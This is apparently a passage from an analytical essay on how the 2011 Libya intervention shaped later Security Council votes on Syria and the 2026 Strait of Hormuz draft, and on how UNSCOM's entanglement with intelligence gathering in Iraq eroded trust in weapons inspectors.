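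Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that this is a false choice, because governments infer what a rival wants partly from what it has done. In their example, Argentina's foreign minister had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight over colonial questions. Argentine officials discussed those precedents before invading the Falkland Islands in 1982, but during the crisis they simply said that Britain did not value the islands enough. A historian who read only the crisis papers would therefore find no sign that reputation mattered. Similarly, a Russian official who argued in 2012 that Washington wanted President Assad gone would have been talking about interests, but might well have believed this partly because of Libya.

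They tested the idea on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. A country that had backed down in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not backed down for ten years. When they left out challenges from the state it had backed down to, the increase was about 60%, so onlookers learned too, but less. The effect also depended on what the dispute was about. Backing down over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while backing down over something else had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, one not clearly distinguishable from zero.

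Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objected in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that the study measures who won earlier disputes, not what other governments thought of the outcomes. The results may show only that states that are good at winning get into fewer fights. This criticism is fair because, although Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo ruled out some other explanations, such as a country being involved in more disputes, their evidence about beliefs is indirect.

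A larger difficulty in applying this debate to Libya is that nearly all of it concerns resolve, the willingness to risk war. A coalition that keeps bombing until a government falls probably gains a reputation for resolve but loses one for restraint. Findings about reputations for resolve make reputations for restraint more plausible, but can't establish that they exist.

Research on military alliances comes closer because it deals with kept and broken promises. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi and colleagues, 2012) argues that governments consider a potential ally's record along with their immediate concerns. According to Narang and LeVeck's *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, Gibler found that states which honoured their alliances were more likely to find allies later, and Mattes found that partners of previously unreliable states wrote more precise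 treaties and added joint military institutions. Narang and LeVeck themselves found that governments tend to bring unreliable states into alliances with several members, where one failure does less harm, and that states with unreliable partners sign more alliances as insurance.

So a bad record often changes the terms of cooperation without ending it, much as safeguards that reduce *c* can keep a wary state cooperating. But while extra allies can make up for an unreliable one that does too little, they don't restrain an implementer that overreaches unless they have a say in choosing the targets.

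Governments may also make allowances for difficult circumstances. In *How International Reputation Matters*, LeVeck and Narang (2017) argue that a broken alliance commitment counts for less if the state broke it in "harder times", because a reliable partner might have done the same. The model gives the same result. If a careful implementer would have stretched the mandate under the pressures of that war just as often as a careless one, 80% of the time, then a rival learns nothing from the overreach about which kind it is dealing with.

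### How far the lesson spreads

A state that mishandles one mandate may keep its good reputation in other areas. Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that all but the newest states have several reputations. They give the example of a teenager who claims to be a programmer and makes a mess of your website. If you have known him for years and he has always done other jobs well, you stop trusting his programming but still let him look after the house.

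On this account, governments should lower their expectations only for agreements that the offending state values no more than the one it broke and that could become harder to keep for similar reasons. A state that breaks a commitment it values highly will probably break lesser ones under the same pressure, but breaking a lesser commitment does not imply that it will break one it values more. Libya would then be a strong warning about other mandates to use force against a government, because a coalition would again be tempted to overthrow that government. It would be a much weaker guide to whether the United States would respect the limits of an agreement to inspect data centres.

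Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, expects wider damage when the broken commitment concerns security, because such a breach suggests that a powerful state lacks restraint. Rivals may respond by arming, forming opposing alliances and refusing informal cooperation. This seems closer to the reaction of Putin, who, according to Gallagher and Wheeler, saw American bad faith confirmed. A government that draws such a broad conclusion will apply it in negotiations that have little to do with civil wars. The statistical finding about territorial disputes favours Downs and Jones, but it covers threats and force between states and may not apply to broken security commitments.

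### When a past abuse is a useful excuse

The state in the last row of the table loses 20 if the implementer stretches the mandate, perhaps because the government under threat is its ally. It will accept at most a 5% risk of that happening. Even an implementer it knew to be careful would pose a 10% risk, so it refuses both before and after the overreach. The pretext problem is that after the overreach, it can cite the abuse as its reason.

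In October 2011 Russia told the Security Council that it had to consider Syria in light of the abused Libya mandate, according to E-International Relations. Oxford Martin School's *What a difference a year makes* accepted that Russia and China's regret over Libya was real, describing "buyers' remorse" and a vow by both never again to provide such an opening. A writer in The American Prospect thought it naive to believe that the two governments had vetoed action on Syria because they felt duped, but accepted that they might have disliked how the Libya intervention affected their interests.

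The Global Observatory's *Libyan Case a Red Herring in Syria Dilemma* (2014) argued that if Libya had been a main reason for the votes on Syria, more governments would have drawn the connection and voted more alike. Yet Brazil, India and Pakistan, all critics of the Libya operation, at times supported drafts that Russia and China vetoed, and only South Africa joined Russia in raising Libya. This is good evidence that resentment over Libya was not enough to produce a veto, but weaker evidence that Libya made no difference to Russia, because states with different stakes can learn the same lesson and vote differently, as the first two rows of the table show.

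An excuse can also change a vote without changing anyone's beliefs. The simple rule leaves out the standing a state loses with other governments when it vetoes a resolution to protect civilians. Take a state with *b* = 1, *c* = 5 and *p* = 0.24, for which permission is worth 0.76 − 1.20, or −0.44. If a veto would lose it 0.6 in standing, it abstains and accepts the smaller loss. If a well-known abuse gives it a respectable reason to refuse and halves the loss of standing to 0.3, it vetoes. Its estimate of the implementer is the same in both cases, but without the earlier overreach it would have let the resolution through. So even if Russia's complaint was largely a pretext, the Libya intervention may have reduced the harm that the vetoes did to Russia's standing.

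Several kinds of evidence could help show whether a state learned from an overreach or is using it as an excuse. Internal records from before a vote would be the best, since officials have less reason to posture in private, although the Falklands case shows why they might not mention the precedent. Timing also helps, as Lavrov objected to the strikes in March 2011, months before Russia first vetoed a draft resolution on Syria. Gallagher and Wheeler recount that Putin publicly rebuked Medvedev over the abstention once regime change had become the coalition's strategy. Criticising his own president in public was an awkward way to prepare an excuse for a later vote, so the rebuke is some of the better evidence that the anger was genuine. It does not show that Putin would have allowed action against Syria if NATO had stopped at Benghazi.

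A government that has learned to fear overreach should be more cautious about broad mandates even when the target is not an ally. If it resists them only when the target is an ally, the alliance explains its resistance better than the precedent does.

Sponsors can test the objection by offering limits. A state worried about a stretched mandate should become more willing to agree if the text excludes force, sets an early end date or lets that state halt the operation, whereas a state in the last row will find another reason to refuse. The result can be hard to interpret, because in Libya the Council began with sanctions and authorised force three weeks later. Russia and China could say that they opposed even a mild resolution on Syria because it might be the first step towards another Resolution 1973. To answer that, the sponsors would have to make the second step harder, for example by stating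 in the text that it gave no basis for force and that any further measure needed a new vote. Russia could still reply that the coalition would act without a new vote.

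## Whether the Security Council became less willing to authorise force

In February 2012 the sponsors of a draft resolution on Syria tried to make that second step harder by noting in the text that nothing in it authorised measures under Article 42, the Charter's article on military force. Russia and China vetoed it anyway. It was their second joint veto on Syria in four months, and they cast a third in July.

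None of the three vetoed drafts would have authorised force, so the vetoes, which many writers have attributed to the Libya intervention, are only indirect evidence of the Council's willingness to authorise it. The mandates that the Council granted after 2011 are better evidence. So is a 2026 draft on the Strait of Hormuz, which began as a full authorisation and ended as little more than a request.

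### Three vetoes on Syria

Syrian security forces had been shooting protesters since March 2011. On 4 October, France, Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom called a vote on a draft resolution that condemned the government's abuses and demanded an end to the violence. Under the draft, the Council would have reviewed the government's conduct after 30 days and considered options including sanctions under Article 41. The sponsors had already given up on immediate sanctions. Nine members voted in favour, and Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained.

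Churkin, still Russia's ambassador, called the draft confrontational and objected to its threat of sanctions. He also complained that the sponsors had refused Russian wording against foreign military intervention. He raised Libya directly, saying Russia was "alarmed" by statements that NATO's reading of the Libya resolutions was a model for future action (Gifkins 2016, *R2P in the UN Security Council*). China objected to the pressure on Syria and the threat of sanctions, but did not mention Libya.

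The February draft, which Morocco introduced, contained no threat of sanctions. It supported an Arab League plan under which President Assad would hand his powers to a deputy, who would work with a unity government until elections. Thirteen members voted for the draft, including India, Pakistan and South Africa. Churkin said the text was unbalanced because it required too little of the armed opposition, and he accused influential governments of calling for regime change. China said the Council should not force a vote while its members were still divided.

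The sponsors had given Russia much of what it had asked for in October on military force, but Russia's vote did not change. That is a reason not to take the October complaint at face value. But the Arab League plan would also have removed Assad from power, which Russia could oppose even without military action, so the vote isn't a clean test.

By July a peace plan drawn up by Kofi Annan, the envoy of the UN and the Arab League, was collapsing. Western members proposed a Chapter VII resolution that gave the government ten days to pull troops and heavy weapons out of towns or face sanctions. It would also have extended the UN observer mission in Syria by 45 days. On 19 July eleven members voted for it, Pakistan and South Africa abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. Churkin said a Chapter VII resolution would open the way to sanctions and then to outside military involvement. China argued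 that pressing only one side would wreck Annan's mediation.

The Council could still agree on Syria when the Syrian government consented. In April 2012 it unanimously approved up to 300 unarmed observers. In September 2013 it unanimously ordered the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons, which Assad had already promised to give up under threat of American air strikes.

### How much Libya explains

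In his Global Observatory article, Alex Bellamy, a scholar of R2P, doubted that Libya had influenced the Syria votes. He noted that Brazil, India and Pakistan had supported some of the vetoed drafts, and that China had not mentioned Libya in any of its formal statements to the Council on Syria. He found Russia inconsistent, since it complained about Libya in October 2011, did not mention it in February 2012, and complained more loudly than ever in July. Bellamy thought the politics of Syria itself contributed more to the deadlock.

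India abstained on the first vetoed draft on Syria in October 2011 but voted for both later ones, including the one under Chapter VII, even as its criticism of the Libya operation grew harsher. It evidently could distrust the coalition's motives in Libya and still vote to threaten Assad with sanctions. Brazil is a much weaker example because it did not support any of the vetoed drafts. It abstained in October, and its term on the Council ended that December.

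China's silence about Libya is harder to interpret. It could mean that Libya did not matter to China, or that China was content to let Russia make the argument. Russia's silence about Libya in February is weaker evidence for Bellamy than it looks, because Churkin objected to regime change, as Russia had over Libya.

On the other side, Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister who helped devise R2P, wrote that agreement on the principle had "simply evaporated" amid recriminations over NATO's conduct. Gifkins also cites Ramesh Thakur, another of its originators, who thought the intervention had damaged the international consensus, and Graham Cronogue, who predicted in 2012 that Russia and China would be "extremely hesitant" to approve R2P again. Evans and Thakur were describing the mood among governments, and they could be right about that even if Libya did not decide any particular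 vote on Syria.

Russia had strong reasons to protect Assad. Syria had been an ally since Soviet times, bought Russian arms and hosted Russia's only naval facility on the Mediterranean. In September 2015 Russia sent its air force to fight for him. A government prepared to go to war for an ally would probably have vetoed resolutions against him even if the Libya intervention had never happened. Russia also went on to veto draft resolutions on aid deliveries and on an inquiry into chemical attacks, which were much further removed from a bombing campaign.

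Russia and China had also vetoed this kind of resolution before the Libya intervention. In January 2007 they blocked a draft that called on Myanmar's military government to release political prisoners and stop attacking civilians in minority areas, but imposed no sanctions. In July 2008 they blocked an arms embargo on Zimbabwe, along with a travel ban and asset freeze on President Robert Mugabe and 13 others. They argued that neither country threatened international peace and that the Council should stay out of both countries' internal affairs.

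On this record, Russia and China departed from their usual practice when they abstained on Resolution 1973 and returned to it when they vetoed resolutions on Syria. The Libya intervention may have reduced the chance of another exception, but it cannot have created their objection, because both governments were already acting on it in 2007.

### R2P becomes a stock phrase

Gifkins found R2P language in one Security Council resolution in the four years before 2011 and in 26 from 2011 to 2014. This increase is evidence that Libya did not turn the Council against R2P.

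Gifkins counts a resolution if it cites the two R2P paragraphs of the 2005 summit, uses the phrase "responsibility to protect" or "responsibility for the protection", or mentions a particular government's responsibility to protect. A sentence reminding South Sudan's government of its duty to its own people is therefore enough. Bellamy reported only 10 resolutions after Libya, partly because he covered a different period. His count started after Resolution 1973 and ran for 33 months, whereas Gifkins included both Libya resolutions and all of 2014. A stricter rule about wording probably explains much of the remaining difference. Both count four resolutions between the 2005 summit and Libya. Even on Bellamy's lower figures, the rate rose from about one resolution every sixteen months to one every three.

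Negotiations over R2P also became easier. In 2006 members argued for six months before they endorsed R2P in a general resolution on protecting civilians, and Russia was the last permanent member to agree. A resolution on Darfur, in western Sudan, took another six months that year. China wanted no mention of R2P and insisted that UN peacekeepers deploy only with Sudan's consent. Britain offered China some language on consent in exchange for keeping R2P in the text. The United States did not want Sudan to appear to have a veto, so Britain proposed wording in which the Council "invites the consent" of the government. Sudan never gave its consent, and the force could not deploy as planned. In 2014 a resolution that referred to the Syrian government's responsibility to protect took two weeks to negotiate, and Russia voted for it.

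Gifkins attributes this to how diplomats draft resolutions. They prefer phrases that members have accepted before, so wording that was controversial at first becomes routine with repetition. The milder wording became routine in this way. From 2011 to 2014, every country-specific resolution that used R2P language referred to that state's duty to its own people. The Council mentioned the wider duty of other states to respond mostly in resolutions on general themes, such as preventing genocide, where no military intervention was imminent.

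Counting resolutions with R2P wording reveals little about the Council's willingness to use force. Gifkins found that 27 of the 30 resolutions with such wording between 2006 and 2014 passed unanimously. The other three concerned small arms, Darfur and Libya, and Darfur and Libya were the only cases in the set where the host government's consent was a central issue. Jennifer Welsh, a former UN special adviser on R2P, similarly observes in *The Responsibility to Protect after Libya & Syria* (2016) that resolutions are "ultimately about words" and do not show how far governments have absorbed the principle.

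In *Farewell the Responsibility to Protect?*, Gallagher (2025) finds the same gap. States endorse R2P in general debates but fail to mention it when atrocities occur, and Gallagher thinks this has left the principle in grave crisis. When Gallagher spoke to officials in a British government unit for preventing mass atrocities, they either knew little about R2P or deliberately avoided the term. Gallagher still rejects the claim that R2P is dead. No government argues that genocide is acceptable, and in 2021 the General Assembly voted by 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to put R2P formally on its agenda.

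### Where the Council has authorised force since

The Council went on authorising force after the Libya operation ended. The table lists prominent cases and leaves out most renewals.

| Date | Task | For–against–abstained | Position of the local authorities | Initial term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2012 | Mali: African force to help retake the north | 15–0–0 | Asked for help | One year |
| Mar 2013 | Eastern Congo: UN brigade to attack armed groups | 15–0–0 | Consented | One year |
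| Dec 2013 | Central African Republic: African force, with French support | 15–0–0 | Asked for help | One year |
| Oct 2015 | High seas off Libya: seizing migrant smugglers' boats | 14–0–1 | Operation kept out of Libyan waters | One year |
| Aug 2016 | South Sudan: 4,000 extra UN troops | 11–0–4 | Hosted the UN mission but at first rejected the extra troops | Four months |
| Oct 2023 | Haiti: Kenyan-led mission against gangs | 13–0–2 | Asked for help | One year |
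| Sept 2025 | Haiti: larger force to replace it | 12–0–3 | Supported it | One year |
| Nov 2025 | Gaza: stabilisation force | 13–0–2 | Israel and the Palestinian Authority accepted it; Hamas did not | To end of 2027 |

The Council has not authorised a war against a functioning government since Libya. It came closest in South Sudan, where government troops had attacked civilians in the capital. The Council told extra peacekeepers to confront anyone, potentially including the army, who was preparing to attack UN sites. Russia and China abstained, partly because the government had not consented. The government later accepted the peacekeepers in principle, under threat of an arms embargo.

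Such authorisations were already rare before Libya, so their absence since then does not show that the Council became less willing to grant them. Resolution 1973 was the first time the Council had authorised force against a functioning state, without its consent, to protect civilians. If such authorisations came at a steady average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years would be *e*^(−*rt*). There was one in the two decades up to Libya, so *r* is about 0.05, and the chance of none in the following 15.7 years is about 45%. The Council had also authorised the removal of Haiti's military rulers in 1994, with the support of the elected president they had overthrown. Counting that case doubles *r* and lowers the chance to about 21%. Neither figure is low enough to show that the rate fell after Libya.

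The calculation does not account for changes in how often the Council had an opportunity to authorise force. Wars in Syria, Myanmar and Sudan have given it many occasions to act since 2011, perhaps more than before, which makes the gap somewhat stronger evidence that it became less willing. But few governments wanted to fight in those countries, so there was often no coalition for the Council to authorise.

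The timing of the votes is more informative, and it fits a general worsening of relations between the great powers better than a reaction to Libya. If Libya had put Russia and China off authorising force in general, they should have been most reluctant soon afterwards. But both voted for the mandates of 2012 and 2013, and even for the 2015 mandate covering the waters off Libya's own coast. They abstained on every mandate in the table from 2016 onwards, including those that Haiti's authorities wanted.

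Vetoes on other subjects suggest the same. Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, counted seven vetoed drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. Its *Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that these drafts covered a range of issues and that the United States cast three of the eight vetoes. The organisation also warns of the "pocket veto", in which a sponsor waters down or never presents a draft because a permanent member threatens to block it. A list of adopted mandates leaves out all such drafts, so it can make the Council look more willing than it is.

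Unlike Resolution 1973, every mandate in the table had an end date. Welsh argues that after Libya, the Council should no longer delegate protection without effective oversight, and recommends expiry dates to force regular reviews. But the end dates can't be attributed simply to Libya, because the Council had often set them before. In 2001, for example, it gave the international force in Afghanistan an initial six months.

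### The vote on the Strait of Hormuz

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran struck back at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases, and attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the oil the world consumes normally passes through the strait. Iran later allowed through some ships it considered "non-hostile".

On 11 March the Council adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours and called for an end to interference with shipping. Russia and China abstained rather than vetoing it, although the text did not mention the American and Israeli strikes that had started the war. Russia's alternative, which blamed nobody by name, received four votes.

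Bahrain then sought a mandate to reopen the strait by force. It circulated a first draft on 21 March on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) shows how much the sponsors gave up in negotiations over the next two weeks.

| Version | What states could do | Limits in the text |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Use "all necessary means" under Chapter VII to secure passage | In and around the strait, until the Council decided otherwise |
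| Third revision | Use force, but without a reference to Chapter VII | Still broad |
| Fourth revision | Use force | The strait and adjacent waters, for at least six months |
| Early April | Use "all defensive means necessary" | Defensive and proportionate action |
| Final draft, 6 April | No authorisation; the Council "strongly encourages" states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorts | Defensive and proportionate action, with no end date |

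Russia and China had the most basic objections, but France, a leader of the Libya coalition, insisted that any force be strictly defensive, and Greece supported France. Britain asked for clearer wording. Sponsors usually circulate a draft with a deadline and treat silence as agreement. Russia and China objected twice under this procedure, and France also objected. According to Al-Monitor's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the word "defensive" appeared to satisfy the French.

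When Bahrain dropped the authorisation, it also dropped the time period. This left the final text vaguer as well as weaker, although an encouragement may not seem to need an end date. The sponsors also repeated a flaw of the Libya mandate. They asked the UN Secretary-General to report after seven days and then every 30 days, but only on attacks by Iran, so nobody would have reported to the Council on how the escorting states behaved.

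The Council voted on 7 April. Eleven members were in favour, Russia and China were against, and Colombia and Pakistan abstained. Iran had until that evening to open the strait or face attacks on its power plants and bridges. President Trump had warned that a "whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not comply (Lederer and Amiri, 2026, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait*).

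In *Explanation of vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia after the UNSC Vote*, Russia's ambassador objected by reminding the Council of the "distorted" Resolution 1973 and what its "loose and expansive interpretation" had led to. He said that trust in states that hid the use of force behind noble pretexts and vague language "was exhausted back then".

Nebenzia said that deleting Chapter VII was no "panacea". The draft still described Iran's actions as a threat to international peace and security, and he argued that states acting in bad faith could use such language to justify force. He also said the scope of the "defensive" measures was unclear and that the sponsors had widened the area by mentioning Bab al-Mandab, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea.

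The point about Chapter VII has some merit. In November 2015 the Council called on states to take "all necessary measures" against Islamic State in Syria and Iraq, without invoking Chapter VII or using the word "authorise". Lawyers disagreed about whether the resolution gave states any new legal authority to use force, but the British government cited it when asking Parliament to approve air strikes in Syria. Russia had voted for the resolution, which was aimed at an enemy of its ally, the Syrian government.

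At the suggestion of Colombia and France, Bahrain had asked participating states to comply fully with international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. Nebenzia took this safeguard as proof that the sponsors had force in mind. By that reasoning, any rule on how to fight shows an intention to fight, so a sponsor can't reassure Russia by adding more of them. He also said that Russia and China had seen "no room for amending the text" from the start and had urged Bahrain to abandon it.

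His claim about exhausted trust does not match Russia's conduct. Russia voted for several mandates to use force in the years after Libya, and in November 2025 it abstained on an American draft for Gaza that authorised "all necessary measures", allowing it to pass. Israel and the Palestinian Authority had accepted the Gaza force, whereas Iran opposed the Hormuz draft, so Russia seems to have cared more about who consented than about which state asked for the mandate.

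China's ambassador, Fu Cong, put more weight on the causes of the war. In *Explanation of Vote by China's Permanent Representative to the UN* (2026), he said the draft ignored those causes and condemned only one side. He also said the draft's references to armed escorts and a threat to international peace were "highly susceptible to misinterpretation or even abuse". He did not support Iran's blockade and called on Iran to restore normal navigation.

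Fu also said that the Council had lessons to learn from "Libya and the Red Sea", whereas China had not mentioned Libya in the Syria debates. The Red Sea is the closer precedent. In January 2024 the Council condemned attacks on ships by the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and took note of states' right to defend their vessels. Russia and China abstained. The United States and Britain began bombing Houthi sites in Yemen the next day. They justified the strikes as self-defence and would probably have launched them without the resolution, but China saw how quickly a bombing campaign on land could follow a resolution about protecting ships.

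### Libya or the war itself

Governments had reason to distrust this draft even without the precedent of Libya, because the United States, which supported it, was already bombing Iran and threatening to destroy far more. Under the simple rule for when to permit a mandate, this evidence alone made the probability of a stretched mandate high. Interfax's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had warned a few days earlier that the resolution could disrupt negotiations or legitimise military action against Iran.

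Both governments had other interests at stake. Iran was a partner of both, and Russia, as a large oil exporter, stood to gain from high prices. China's interests were more mixed. Fung and Ghiselli (2026), in *Iran Crisis Puts China's UN Diplomacy to the Test*, point out that China had coal, oil reserves and ships that could still pass through the strait, but that a long war threatened the exports on which its economy depends. It also wanted stable relations with Washington and was expecting a visit from Trump. They describe the veto as pragmatic but also take the Libya reference seriously, because Trump's threats fed Chinese fears that the resolution could be used to justify regime change.

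The March vote helps to separate these explanations. Russia and China had the same interests in Iran then, during the same war, but they let through a resolution that also didn't mention the American and Israeli strikes and also called Iran's conduct a threat to peace. One-sidedness alone had not been enough for a veto. The main addition in April was the encouragement to send warships, which suggests that the fear of giving cover for military action was real and helped to decide the vote. It doesn't show that the fear came from Libya, since Trump's threats had also become more extreme by April.

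France objected to a broad mandate, asked for a defensive one and voted in favour once the text was narrow enough. Russia and China obtained larger concessions, including the removal of the authorisation itself, but still voted against. They behaved like states that would accept almost no risk of a mandate being stretched.

The veto had little direct effect on what the United States could do. Its ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the result did not restrict American action in self-defence. Nebenzia likewise argued that the Charter's right of self-defence already allowed states to protect their ships without a resolution. The dispute was mainly over whether the Council would approve operations that the Americans believed they could carry out anyway.

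The United States and Iran announced a ceasefire shortly after the vote. On 16 April the General Assembly held the debate that now follows every veto, and Russia's deputy ambassador, Anna Evstigneeva, again cited the broad reading of Resolution 1973 (transcript in United Nations, *General Assembly*, 2026). Russia and China both claimed that their vetoes had helped to make the ceasefire possible. Fu said the veto had "created favourable conditions" for it (UNifeed, *UN / Strait of Hormuz Veto*, 2026). The ceasefire did follow the vetoes, but this is weak evidence that they helped, since Trump's deadline expired on the day of the vote and mediators were already at work.

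The sponsors tried again with a later draft that restored the reference to Chapter VII but avoided explicit permission to use force (Marine Link). In September, Russia and China also vetoed the renewal of a panel that monitored sanctions on Iran (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Five days later, diplomats said that France had begun drafting another resolution with the United States, this time for an international mission to restore traffic through the Strait of Hormuz (Irish, 2026, *France mulls new UN Security Council resolution on Hormuz, diplomats say*).

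## How inspectors lose the trust of the states they inspect

When France began work on that draft in September 2026, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had not seen Iran's bombed enrichment plants for fifteen months. A treaty requires Iran to let them in, but Iran said routine inspection was impossible while it was under attack.

The Libyan government could not end the mandate used against it, and the states that felt deceived had to wait for the next vote to respond. An inspected state is in a stronger position because it controls inspectors' access. If it believes that they have overreached, it can shut them out, or let them in but show them very little, even without a veto.

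### Why an honest request can look hostile

A government with something to hide leaves it out of its declarations, so inspectors will miss it unless somebody tells them where to look. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) observed that UN inspectors' success in Iraq had "always depended on intelligence", such as a satellite photograph or a defector's tip, and that the teams were running out of leads.

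Inspectorates have no spies, so they rely on governments for intelligence. The best-informed governments are often the inspected state's enemies, because they have spied on it the most. These governments want to know what the inspectors found, if only to check whether their source was right. Information can therefore flow back to them even if nobody intended to misuse the inspections.

Inspecting a state and spying on it overlap most when the state hides its weapons records with the troops who guard its ruler, as inspectors believed Iraq did. An honest inspector and a spy would then both ask to enter the same building. The host could learn almost nothing from the request about which one was asking, so it would rely on what it already believed.

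Spying by inspectors also makes a state's refusal of a visit less informative. Suppose inspectors think there is a 50% chance that a state is hiding weapons. A state that is hiding them refuses a visit 90% of the time, and an innocent one refuses 10% of the time. After a refusal, the chance that the state is hiding weapons rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. Now suppose the state learns that inspection teams have included spies. If an innocent state would then refuse 60% of the time, and a guilty one still 90%, a refusal raises the chance only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. The inspectors get less access and learn much less from a refusal, and a guilty state can cite the spying as a respectable reason to refuse.

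### Iraq and the borrowed inspectors

In April 1991, after a coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and supervise their destruction, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. Iraq could not freely export oil until the Council agreed that the country had disarmed.

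That August the Council demanded immediate and unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle the inspectors wished to see. As in Libya, where the Council authorized "all necessary measures", the mandate allowed almost any means that served its purpose, in this case disarmament.

UNSCOM had few resources of its own for such a large task. It relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments, according to the United Nations (2000) plan for its successor. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane, which photographed Iraq for UNSCOM.

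Iraq cheated from the start of the inspections. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying uranium enrichment equipment. In September they held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents on the nuclear programme. Until 1995 Iraq denied having made biological weapons, and it disclosed much more that August after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. It had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991, so it later struggled to prove they were gone.

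By 1996 UNSCOM was trying to find out how the concealment worked, and it began eavesdropping on the people it thought were responsible. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial equipment that picked up the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost security forces. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. American and UN officials confirmed the account to Lippman and Gellman.

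UNSCOM's head, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, defended this by telling The Boston Globe that the Council's resolutions allowed it to accept help from all member countries. If Saddam's guards were moving banned documents, listening to them served the mandate. But the recordings could also help someone find Saddam himself, and two of the three countries receiving them bombed Iraq before the end of 1998.

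American agencies went further without UNSCOM's knowledge. Gellman (1999) reported, citing American officials and documents, that for three years they had hidden agents and spying equipment in the UN teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, UNSCOM needed equipment in 1996 to relay pictures from its cameras at Iraqi plants to its Baghdad headquarters. The American technicians who installed it reportedly added antennas that intercepted microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Gellman wrote that, by all accounts, UNSCOM neither authorised the spying nor benefited from it.

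Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in August 1998, told The Boston Globe that the United States had "bullied their way in" and taken over UNSCOM's own eavesdropping system. He said that by the time he left, the United States had not given UNSCOM a single briefing on what it heard. Butler denied having let the United States take charge.

The evidence that American intelligence exploited UNSCOM's access is strong, because much of it came from American officials. *The New York Times*, quoted by the American media-watch group FAIR, reported them as saying that spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. It is much less clear that UNSCOM knowingly spied for Washington, or that the information served efforts to overthrow Saddam. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that administration officials admitted receiving intelligence but called it a byproduct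 of the inspections. A White House spokesman told CBS News that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM was used for "regime-change activities". That denial did not cover intelligence from the hidden antennas, which was not gathered to support UNSCOM.

Newspapers disagreed about what the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, knew. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?* noted that one paper reported he had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped with the eavesdropping, while another reported he had told his staff that he knew nothing about it.

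### The end of UNSCOM and the rules for its successor

Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in November 1997, calling them spies. They returned within days, after Russia mediated. Later reports showed that the spying charge was partly true, though it had looked like an excuse at the time and to some extent probably was one.

In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections, and at the end of October it also stopped routine monitoring. It backed down in November under threat of air strikes. On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq had still not cooperated fully. He withdrew his staff the next day, on the advice of an American diplomat, and within hours the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Their targets included the forces that guarded Saddam, whose radio traffic UNSCOM had recorded. Critics alleged that the recordings were used to help choose the targets,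 but this was never publicly established.

UNSCOM left Iraq before the US-UK bombing, and Iraq then refused to let it return. Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999) incorrectly says that Iraq expelled UNSCOM after the bombing. The main newspaper reports of spying did not cause the breakdown, because they appeared only the following January, but Iraq's suspicions of spying contributed to it. The reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return, and the Arms Control Association wrote that they might have "fatally undermined" its credibility.

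A year later the Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) under Resolution 1284. Eleven members voted for the resolution, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* describes it as a compromise between the governments that insisted on disarmament, mainly the United States and Britain, and those that wanted to lift the sanctions, mainly France and Russia.

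| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly lent by governments | Mostly UN employees, forbidden to take instructions from any government |
| Who paid them | Mostly their own governments | The UN, with money from Iraqi oil exports |
| Intelligence | Came from governments, and findings went back to some of them | Governments could supply it but could expect none in return |
| Oversight | Reports to the Council | Reports every three months, and a College of Commissioners to advise the chairman |

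Each of these changes had a drawback. A government that gets nothing in return has less reason to share its best tips. Because UNMOVIC paid its own staff, it no longer relied on inspectors paid by member governments, but it also had more difficulty bringing in specialists who already worked for a defence ministry. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that some Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms control experts off the new team, and said that UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, was resisting those members.

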